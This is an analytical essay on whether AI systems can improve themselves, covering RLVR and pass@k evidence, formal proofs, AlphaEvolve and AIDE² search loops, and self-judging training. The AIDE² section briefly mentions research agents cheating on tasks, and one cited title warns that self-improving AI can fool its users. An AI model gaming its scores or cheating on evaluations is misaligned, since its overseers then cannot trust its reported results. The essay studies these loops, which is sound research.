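One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that standard RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps because the training objective penalizes the model for moving away from a fixed reference copy, and this penalty eventually outweighs the reward. Prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), a method from NVIDIA, periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model so that training can continue.

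NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) applies this technique to a small model in eight successive runs on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles. The ProRL developers argue that base models catch up mainly in fields such as mathematics, where they are already heavily trained, and that RLVR can add much more elsewhere.

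In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues, some of them at NVIDIA, tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Out of 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that its base model never did, 39 of them outside mathematics, but it failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Results on graph coloring, a puzzle in which linked points must have different colors, supported both sides of the dispute. On one hard form of the puzzle, the first ProRL model succeeded 96% of the time and the base model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts per question both solved everything. On another form, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. Longer training evidently can enable a model to solve some new problems, though in this test the model lost more than it gained.

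Smaller experiments help explain when this happens. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Applying both in turn to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. After RLVR, two of the models still scored zero, while the third, Gemma, solved 48% on a single attempt. Gemma's logs record occasional solutions to six of the 2,000 training problems before training, which were evidently enough for RLVR to start improving it.

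Qu then gave the models 100 worked examples of combined operations before RLVR. One of the two models that had been stuck now improved from 6% to 45% on a single attempt. Its pass@64 also rose, from 18% to 48%, so training did more than make its existing successes reliable. Qu concludes that the dispute has no single answer, because the effect of RLVR depends on what the model can do beforehand. If the model already solves a problem fairly often, training mostly makes it more consistent. If it has the necessary skills but rarely combines them, training can help it solve new problems, provided it occasionally produces a complete solution.

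Other experiments differ slightly on what a model must already know for RLVR to teach it something new. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that already had the component skills stayed ahead of its pre-RLVR version at up to 512 attempts. When the model lacked those skills, the pre-RLVR version caught up by 32 attempts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve chains of three to five parts, but models that had seen only single parts learned nothing from RLVR. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy. These experiments used small models, mostly on artificial tasks, so they show what can block learning but not how often this happens in the largest models.

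A few dozen examples from outside can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues identified problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, had a teacher write solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with RLVR. After three rounds, the model's pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than the base model's, while ordinary RLVR had lowered it by 0.5 points. However, the company with the strongest model has no better model to learn from, so it would have to get the first solutions from people or a very long search.

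### How pass@k can mislead

The case that base models already have the ability rests largely on pass@k, which counts lucky guesses as successes. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers. Random guessing has a 97% chance of solving any one of them within 100 attempts. The paper proposes counting a problem only if the model solves it in at least a given share of its attempts. Across five kinds of mathematics problem, a base model solved 1.1% of the problems in at least 80% of its attempts, compared with 12.0% after GRPO.

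Guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because Yue and colleagues also found it in coding, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest competition problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution had valid reasoning.

Pass@k can also exaggerate what training adds. If a base model fails a problem in all 256 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. When a trained model solves that problem, the ability may look new even though the base model might have solved it with a few hundred more attempts.

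No number of attempts can fully distinguish a rare ability from a missing one. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model normally assigns at least a tiny probability to every possible text, including every correct solution. In practice, the important measure is how many attempts it would take to find a correct solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can create new abilities by improving the steps a model can already perform. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will succeed in about 12% of attempts.

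The base model could already do each step, but hardly anyone would pay for a million attempts at every problem, so sharpening can amount to a new ability on long tasks. The model would almost never receive a reward for the full task, so it still has to practice the steps elsewhere, such as on shorter problems that use them.

### A model that sets its own problems

A model may be able to write those shorter problems itself. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model both set the problems and solve them. The model writes a short Python program and an input for it. The Python interpreter runs the program, rejects it if it crashes or gives different outputs on two runs, and otherwise records the output. The model then has to supply the output, an input that produces a given output, or a program that fits several examples. The interpreter checks the answer by running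 the code.

A correct answer earns a reward of 1. The reward for setting a problem is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts in which the model solves it, except that the reward is 0 if the model always or never solves it. Setting a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and setting one it solves seven times in eight earns 0.125. This pushes the model to set problems that are hard but not impossible for it, and the difficulty can rise as it improves.

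A coding model with seven billion parameters trained only on coding problems it wrote itself, starting from a single program that returns its input. Its score rose from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks. Its combined average was higher than that of similar models trained on thousands of problems that people had selected. However, the model had already learned from human text and code before this training began.

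Zhao and colleagues also found that larger models gained more. Models with 14 billion and seven billion weights both started at about 40%, but the larger gained 13.2 points overall and the smaller 10.2. The smallest model, with three billion weights, gained 5.7 points and seemed to level off on the kinds of problem it practiced. This is encouraging for a loop that produces larger successors, but in this experiment people chose the sizes, and no model designed or trained the next.

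These scores come from single attempts, so they don't show whether the loop extended the model's range. *INFUSER* (2026), which describes another self-training method, did test this. Its model stayed ahead of the base model through 128 attempts on four mathematics benchmarks. On a benchmark of general reasoning, the base model caught up after four. (Some methods do without a verifier and train a model on its own judgments, which raises the separate problem of whether it can check its own work.)

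### Formal mathematics

Formal mathematics offers the most reliable check. In the proof checker Lean, a theorem is a statement in a programming language, and the model writes its proof in the same language. Lean translates the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program checks that each one follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. For training, an attempt scores 1 if Lean accepts the complete proof and 0 otherwise. The scoring program must also reject any proof that adds its own axioms or uses Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

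A model can't pass this check with a lucky guess, because it has to supply the whole proof. But a nearly finished proof scores 0, and someone still has to choose the right theorem, as Keles pointed out.

By autumn 2026, AI had proved results far beyond competition problems. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, but in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof relies on.

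OpenAI's model also determined the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers grows with *n*. The method taught in school takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. In October, OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4. The computer scientist Amir Shpilka soon wrote up the argument and included an explicit algorithm (Shpilka, 2026, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*). A 111-page paper published on November 24 proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that this disproves the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2.

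Outsiders could easily repeat the check. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, rebuilt OpenAI's Lean proof and ran it through two separately written checkers, which both accepted it. Recognizing what the paper contained was harder. On the way to the main result, the model proved that deciding whether all the items in a list are different takes more than a linear number of basic logical operations. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that this answered a question from the 1970s and nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

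These proofs are strong evidence against the claim that AI can only repeat solutions it has seen, but weaker evidence about RLVR. The model behind the matrix result is unreleased, so outsiders can't compare it with its base model or tell how much of its ability came from checkable rewards, human examples or long searches. The committee's complaint about credit suggests that the proofs may combine known ideas in new ways, but such combinations were the hardest thing to learn in the smaller experiments.

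### From solved problems to a better successor

Solving a problem doesn't by itself improve the next model. Even the matrix result has no immediate effect, although AI training consists largely of matrix multiplication. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices and ignores constant factors, and earlier methods with low exponents have been too cumbersome to use.

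A more direct route is to train the next base model on the current model's verified solutions. RLVR makes rare successes common, and the verifier discards the failures. The next model would then start with higher success rates on hard problems, so more of its groups would contain something to learn from. Developers could also keep verified solutions from earlier versions, so that the next model regains abilities that the last one lost because of RLVR. This would improve its mathematics or coding. Whether it would also become better at designing successors depends on how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to the rest of AI research.

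A fairer version of the pass@k comparison could settle whether RLVR creates ability. Researchers would give the base model as much computing for extra attempts as the trained model had used in training, then test both on unfamiliar theorems in Lean. If the trained model still proved theorems that the base model could not, RLVR would have expanded what the model can prove with a practical amount of computing. To test for compounding, researchers would train the next base model on the verified proofs, without a stronger teacher, and repeat the comparison with the same budget. Ability would be compounding if each round made more new theorems provable than the round before.

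## What evolutionary search with an automatic score feeds back into AI development

Training on verified solutions is an indirect way to turn solved problems into a better model. AI companies can also search directly for improvements to the software and chips they use to train models. Such searches are often easy to score automatically, because a computer can time a program and compare its output with the correct one. Google has published several results from such searches, including how much computing they saved.

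### How the search works

In evaluator-driven evolutionary search, a language model proposes variants of a program, an automatic score ranks them, and the best ones seed the next round. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe in detail. A user supplies a starting program, which can be crude but has to run, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

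1. It draws a parent from a database of programs it has already scored, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with edits, each of which pairs a passage of the parent's code with its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program through the scoring function.
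5. If the program does well enough, it enters the database, where later rounds can pick it as a parent.

Scoring one program can take around 100 hours of computing, so users can split the test into stages of increasing difficulty and drop weak programs early, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

If every round started from the highest-scoring program, the search would soon only refine a single idea. AlphaEvolve's database draws on two older methods to prevent this. One keeps separate populations, called islands, so that a promising new program doesn't have to compete with every established one. The other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features and keeps the best of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of these features. A short program can therefore survive alongside a longer one that scores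 higher, and may later lead to a program better than both.

Within a single search, later rounds build on earlier ones. When Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time, the results were clearly worse for the same amount of computing. One of their best programs for finding faster ways to multiply matrices needed 15 successive changes.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve and its successors

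AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that could change only one Python function, usually 10 to 20 lines long. FunSearch needed millions of samples from a language model, and scoring each program could take no more than 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language, needs only thousands of samples, and can spend hours on scoring. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

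More importantly for self-improvement, AlphaEvolve does better as its language models improve, while FunSearch did no better with larger ones. A discovery that helped Google train a stronger model could therefore lead to a stronger search with AlphaEvolve, but would not have done so with FunSearch.

Other developers soon built open-source versions of AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. In November, *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) described MaxKernel, a Google system that specializes in kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip. For eight kernels already in use, MaxKernel's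 versions ran on average 2.32 times as fast as the human-written ones.

### What came back to AI development

Google's scheduling software decides which machine in a data center gets each job. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more work even if its processors are idle, so a poor choice wastes computing capacity. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines, using a simulator that replayed past workloads to score candidates. The formula has recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources since the company adopted it.

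AlphaEvolve also worked on a kernel that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's main family of models. The kernel divides each large multiplication into smaller blocks, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing their size. The search used half of the matrix shapes that Google's developers had used, and the other half were kept for testing the result. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Finding it took days, while earlier rules had taken several months of engineering work. In a separate search, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for the Transformer's attention mechanism by 32%, but that kernel was for running a finished model, not for training one.

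AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs). Other design software later found the same unnecessary bits independently, so the finished chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google was regularly using the system to design TPUs. It also reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing fast temporary memory, when a similar effort had once taken people months. The announcement lists many other successes but no second cut in Gemini's training time.

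Google has since made a broader claim, which probably covers much more than faster kernels. Qué!'s *Google lo admite* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind attributes part of Gemini 4's improvement to recursive self-improvement. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents control some of the computing used to develop the next Gemini models. These reports don't show how much of the improvement came from automatic searches, or whether each generation of Gemini contributes more to its successor than the last one did.

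### How far 1% cuts can go

If each improvement cuts training time by 1%, *n* of them leave 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> of the original time. Halving it takes

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69

separate improvements.

Further savings in training time can't all come from the same kernel. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that reduced total training time by 1%, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the total, so eliminating it entirely would have saved only about 5%. To halve training time, Google would have to find savings in many other parts of the process, none of which can save more than the time it now takes.

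The saving would also have to speed up the search for the next one. Suppose the first search takes a month and each 1% cut in training time makes the following search 1% shorter. The 69 cuts would then take 50 months instead of 69. If the 1% cuts never ran out, an unlimited number of searches would fit into 100 months. But if each cut were half the size of the one before, together they would save less than 2%. The outcome depends much more on whether sizeable improvements keep coming than on the size of the first one.

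Larger gains are possible when the starting code is less efficient. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes the payments company Klarna, which doubled the speed of one of its largest training systems in three weeks, during which AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs. That one search achieved as much as 69 successive 1% cuts in training time would. The gain was most likely so large because nobody had spent years optimizing Klarna's code, as Google's engineers had with Gemini's. A second search on the same system would probably find much less.

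People also have to set up each search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. An engineering director at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says engineers there are still responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. In Der Spiegel (2026), Zitong Yang points out that people still decide which part of the code an AI system should improve.

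Little carries over from one search to the next. AlphaEvolve can revise some of the instructions in its own prompts, which improved its results, but the language models that propose the edits don't learn from the search. Chen and colleagues describe a more general problem called "scientific amnesia," in which automated research gets better results without accumulating knowledge about how to do research. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next generation of models on AlphaEvolve's discoveries, so that those models might then improve AlphaEvolve. In 2025 they called the gains so far moderate and estimated that each round of this larger loop took months.

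AlphaEvolve's results are good evidence that easy verification lets AI systems contribute to their own development. They are much weaker evidence that these contributions compound, because nobody has published a sequence of searches in which each gain led to another at least as large.

### Searches for a better searcher

A search could have more lasting effects if it improved the system that does the searching. Only two of the four projects often cited as examples do this.

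| System | What the score measured | What changed | What stayed fixed | Whether later rounds gained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Success on programming tasks | The coding agent's own code | The language model and the rules for choosing parents | No sign of acceleration |
| Autoresearch | How well a small model predicts text after five minutes of training | The training script | The agent that edits the script | The searcher never improves |
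| Prime Intellect's NanoGPT search | Training speed and model quality | The training configuration | The task and its scoring | Unknown |
| AIDE² | Results on hidden data from AI research tasks | The research agent's own code | The language models, the tasks and the agent that writes the changes | No sign of acceleration |

Autoresearch and the NanoGPT search produce better ways to train a small model. Bouchard reports in *Your AI Can Improve Itself — Or Fool You* that the head of Shopify got a 19% gain overnight from 37 autoresearch experiments. The AI company Prime Intellect ran a much larger search on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. According to Kirgis and colleagues, its agents beat the human baseline. That result shows how far the search got, but not whether its gains were growing. Better training methods would improve the model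 doing the search only if they also worked at that model's size and someone used them to train it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes the system that runs the search, and its earlier gains seemed to contribute to later ones. But its score measured skill at programming, not at improving AI systems.

### AIDE²

The company Weco AI chose a score closer to the skill that self-improvement needs. It announced AIDE² on July 14, 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains how AIDE² works.

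AIDE² consists of two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a metric and a fixed amount of money, and tries to improve the code until the money runs out. It might have to train a model, write a strategy for a difficult scheduling puzzle, or improve the prompts and memory of another AI agent. The research agent sees a public score for each attempt. It finally submits one solution to each task, and a separate program tests these on hidden data. The agent's grade is its average hidden score,

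*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *r*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the solution that agent *a* submits for task *t*, *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the hidden score for that task, and *T* is the number of tasks.

In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best version so far. If the rewrite gets a higher grade, the next round edits it instead. Every version gets the same budget, so a higher grade can't come from a larger budget. The language models stay the same throughout, with Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer one.

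Weco ran AIDE² for eight days without human involvement. It tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A commercial research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and reread its entire history at every step. The final version switches between five general strategies, such as rewriting aggressively or keeping things simple. Every fifth step, it takes the best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy. It also reads short summaries instead of the full history, which made its prompts seven to about 50 times shorter. Some other changes had no effect. For example, a new rule meant to avoid solutions that had scored well by luck never changed which solution the agent chose.

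Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run.

| Benchmark | Original agent | After 47 steps | After 85 steps | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Machine learning research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
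| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

These results are the best evidence that a loop of this kind can produce an agent that is better at search in general. The improved agents did better on all four benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the run. The weather and research-code tests also used different language models from the run, so the improvements weren't just ways of getting more out of Gemini 3 Flash. In a separate test, the later agents cheated less often.

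The comparison with two years of human work is less impressive than it sounds. The human-built agent was a weak baseline on programming contests, where it scored slightly below even the original agent. On research code, it scored almost the same as the final agent. The difference was large on the weather benchmark, but that benchmark is a single task that each agent attempted three times.

### Whether the gains feed later gains

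Five of AIDE²'s seven accepted rewrites came in the first half of the run. By step 47, the agent had made about 70% of its eventual gain on programming contests and essentially all of its gain on the other three benchmarks. That looks more like saturation than acceleration, although one run is weak evidence of a trend.

The number of accepted rewrites is also weak evidence that the loop was building on its own progress. Suppose every grade were an independent random draw from the same distribution, with no progress at all. Version *k* would then have a 1/*k* chance of beating all the earlier ones, so the expected number of new bests among 99 rewrites would be

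1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run, and two and four in two further runs, an average of 4.3. The benchmark results show that the final agent is better than the original. But a loop that tried many unrelated rewrites and kept the lucky ones could have accepted a similar number.

The main run couldn't have shown that better agents make better improvements, because Weco's human-built agent ran the outer loop throughout and wrote all 99 rewrites. AIDE² is recursive in the sense that each accepted version becomes the starting point for the next, as with Karpathy's training script. For the gains to compound, the improved agent would also have to be better at finding further improvements.

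Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they called the ignition test. They took the agent from step 47 and improved it further in six runs of 50 steps each. The agent rewrote itself in three runs, and the human-built agent rewrote it in the other three. The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 for the self-improving runs and 0.782 for the others. The self-improving runs approached their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others. This may mean that the new agent works faster, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs of each kind too few to tell, and they say that more runs, with full tests of each resulting agent, would be prohibitively expensive.

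The main run had also ended at 0.778, so there may be a ceiling near 0.78. The cause could be the language model, the budget or the tasks, and the loop can't change any of them. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes this as a general problem for agents that rewrite their own code. Once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can measure, its improvement slows or stops. The paper proposes a way past this point, but any test that changes along with the agent makes it harder to tell whether the agent is still improving.

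A larger ignition test could show whether such loops compound. In half of the runs, each improved agent would take over the rewriting, and in the other half the original agent would keep doing it. Both halves would have the same budget, and the researchers would compare them after every takeover on new tasks with plenty of room for improvement. If the self-improving runs gained more with each takeover while the other runs' gains did not grow, improvements to the searcher would be helping to produce later ones. If the self-improving runs moved ahead once and then gained no faster than the others, they would have produced a better searcher but not a compounding loop.

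## Whether a model can check its own work

AlphaEvolve and AIDE² can search only for improvements that a program can score. If a learned judge could grade research proposals or explanations accurately enough, these could be checked cheaply too. Compounding might still depend on cheap verification, but that would rule it out for far fewer kinds of work.

In the most self-contained version, one model writes several answers to each question, judges them, and trains on the ones it judged best.

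### The generation-verification gap

This can help only if the model recognizes good answers more reliably than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the difference with the generation-verification gap. Suppose model *f* writes answers and model *g* scores them. Reweighting *f*'s answers by *g*'s scores gives a new distribution,

*f*<sub>*g*</sub>(*y* | *x*) ∝ *f*(*y* | *x*) × *w*(*s*<sub>*g*</sub>(*x*, *y*)),

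where *x* is the question, *y* an answer, *s*<sub>*g*</sub> the score and *w* a weight. A simple filter gives a weight of 1 to answers that score above a threshold and 0 to the rest. If *U* is the average quality of the answers, such as the share that are correct, the gap is

gap(*f*, *g*) = *U*(*f*<sub>*g*</sub>) − *U*(*f*).

In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model. Suppose it writes 100 answers and gets 40 right. As a judge, it accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so 32 right and 18 wrong answers pass. The accepted answers are 64% correct, up from 40%, so the gap is 24 percentage points. If it accepted 80% of both kinds, accuracy would stay at 40% and the gap would be zero.

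If the model learns to produce answers like the accepted ones, its accuracy rises to 64%. If the judge's error rates stay the same, a second round would raise it to 83% and a third to 93%. These later gains assume that the judge makes fresh mistakes each time. If it always accepts the same wrong answers, everything the model writes after the first round will pass, and accuracy will stay at 64%.

### Where models can judge their own answers

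Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question and judge each answer once. On two sets of mathematics problems, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap if they reasoned before judging. The smallest models had almost no gap, although they solved some of the problems. Measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement, the gap grew with the amount of computing used to train the model. With a fixed judge, however, the gap shrank as the model writing the answers got stronger, probably because a better model's mistakes are harder to notice.

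On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point even for a model that answered 41% of them correctly. A task that is easy for a program to check can evidently still be hard for a language model to check. A program can check a finished Sudoku instantly, but among the Qwen-2 models only the largest, with 72 billion weights, could usefully check its own solutions to 4×4 puzzles. Using those checks to filter its solutions raised its accuracy from 9% to 26%.

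A model may be able to check trivia it has half learned. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could tell true statements from false ones before they could supply the answers themselves, and the gap usually closed with more training. But a model can also be a poor judge of facts that have changed. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an answer in the training data, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

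A model can even learn to recognize correct answers that it can't produce. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick out routes that visit every point in a network exactly once and return to the start. It chose correctly 99% of the time on new networks but never produced a correct route. However, its training examples already showed which routes were correct, so its ability to judge them came from outside information.

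### Sharpening

A model that trains only on its own judgments gets no such information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how it can still improve. They call the process sharpening, because it moves probability toward the answers that the model already rates highly. If *r*(*y* | *x*) is the model's own rating of answer *y*, a fully sharpened model always gives the answer

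*ŷ* = argmax<sub>*y*</sub> *r*(*y* | *x*).

In the simplest case, the rating is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. A model that picks the likeliest token at each step can miss its most probable answer. Suppose it gives "Let" a 60% probability as the first word, followed by three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. It gives "Since" a 40% probability, followed by one continuation with a 90% probability, so that answer has a probability of 36%. The model picks "Let" and misses the likeliest answer. Finding the likeliest answer can take an enormous search, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Huang and colleagues found that drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable one often beat picking the likeliest token at every step.

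Training can build this preference into the model. With a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from the original model π, the best new distribution is

π′(*y* | *x*) ∝ π(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*y* | *x*) / *β*) = π(*y* | *x*)<sup>1 + 1/*β*</sup>.

At *β* = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, one round changes these to 66%, 24% and 11%, and a second raises the first answer to 87%. Accuracy rises if the most probable answer is correct and falls if it isn't. Either way, further rounds change little once that answer has nearly all the probability.

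Experiments fit this account fairly well. When Song and colleagues repeated their procedure on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 billion to 72 billion weights. Accuracy over many attempts also fell, which suggests that the models were losing correct answers they had rarely produced. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise reports that models trained on rewards they generate themselves improve at first and later collapse.

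### Loops without an outside check

A loop might avoid this fate by giving the model new problems. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a share *p* of its answers match that one, the Challenger earns

1 − 2|*p* − 1/2|,

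minus a penalty for writing problems that resemble each other. The reward is highest when half of the answers match. The Solver then trains on problems where three to seven of its ten answers agreed.

Three rounds of R-Zero raised a four-billion-weight model's average score on mathematics benchmarks by about 6.5 points. Absolute Zero achieved a smaller gain in the same comparison, even though a Python interpreter checks its answers. However, Absolute Zero trains on code, while R-Zero trains on mathematics. These results suggest that a model can sometimes improve without an outside check, but the smallest model peaked after one round of R-Zero and the four-billion-weight model after three, and then both got worse.

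The accuracy of R-Zero's labels, measured against a stronger model's answers, also fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The Challenger's reward makes this decline likely because it favors problems on which the Solver's answers disagree, and majority votes are least reliable on those problems. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) computes the correct answers to video reasoning problems by running code, and found that majority voting would have given the wrong label to 52.5% of the groups of answers. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that trains alongside the Challenger and Solver, but a judge trained only inside the loop can learn the loop's mistakes.

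*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with correct answers. It uses puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who. A model with four billion weights wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. The model was then trained to prefer the solutions it had mostly accepted over those it had mostly rejected.

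| Rounds of self-judged training | Correct on one attempt | Gain from the round (points) | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | – | 78.0% |
| 1 | 40.7% | 9.7 | 77.4% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 2.6 | 78.2% |
| 3 | 44.1% | 0.8 | 78.8% |

The last column hardly changes, as expected from sharpening. The gains shrank instead of compounding, even though the model became a better judge. In a test with 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, its verdicts were right 55% of the time before training and 72% after one round.

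The model could still have learned more, and the weak point was evidently its judging. When Qi and colleagues used the correct answers instead of the model's own verdicts in the third round, accuracy reached 52.6%. Moving from easy puzzles to harder ones helped both methods, but accuracy reached only 44.8% with self-judging, compared with 53.3% with correct answers.

A larger model, with 12 billion weights, did much better. It reached 52.8% by criticizing and revising its own solutions, compared with 53.6% for training with correct answers. Revising was riskier for the smaller model: in 100 cases, one revision corrected 27 wrong answers and made 12 right ones wrong. Qi and colleagues leave open whether the trend continues at larger sizes, and the largest current models may well judge such puzzles better. But the advantage may not extend to less well-defined tasks. When the smaller model trained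 on a broad collection that included proofs and scientific questions, its score on a standard mathematics benchmark rose by only 1.6 points.

Models that repeatedly criticize and revise their own work without further training also tend to stop improving it. DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, had three small models revise their answers ten times in 144 sequences. Without outside feedback, the amount of text that changed between versions fell by 55% from the first rounds to the sixth and seventh. In separate runs, the amount of change rose 28% after a single outside check, such as a calculation, in the third round. This is weak evidence about quality, because a model that already has the right answer should stop changing it. The stronger evidence is that accuracy on arithmetic and coding stayed level or fell slightly in the runs without a check.

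Chen and colleagues describe a similar result for literary translation, where revision improved fluency and style much more than fidelity to the original. They report that nearly all new systems for revising answers use an outside signal, such as running code or looking up a source.

### Judges that learn from outside the loop

A learned judge can use outside information without consulting a person every time. One way is to give it a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions this way. For each question, a stronger model wrote the criteria and their weights, and a judge marked which criteria an answer met. The reward is

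*r* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*j*</sub>*c*<sub>*j*</sub> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*j*</sub>,

where *w*<sub>*j*</sub> is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. An answer about chest pain might earn five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and one for explaining a likely cause. If it did only the first, its reward would be 5/6.

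On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the trained model scored roughly 30% higher in relative terms than one whose judge gave each answer a single overall score. The judge got its outside information from reference answers, which the stronger model consulted when writing the criteria. HealthBench uses a model to apply criteria written by doctors, so the result shows that rubrics can teach a model to meet those criteria, but not that patients would do better.

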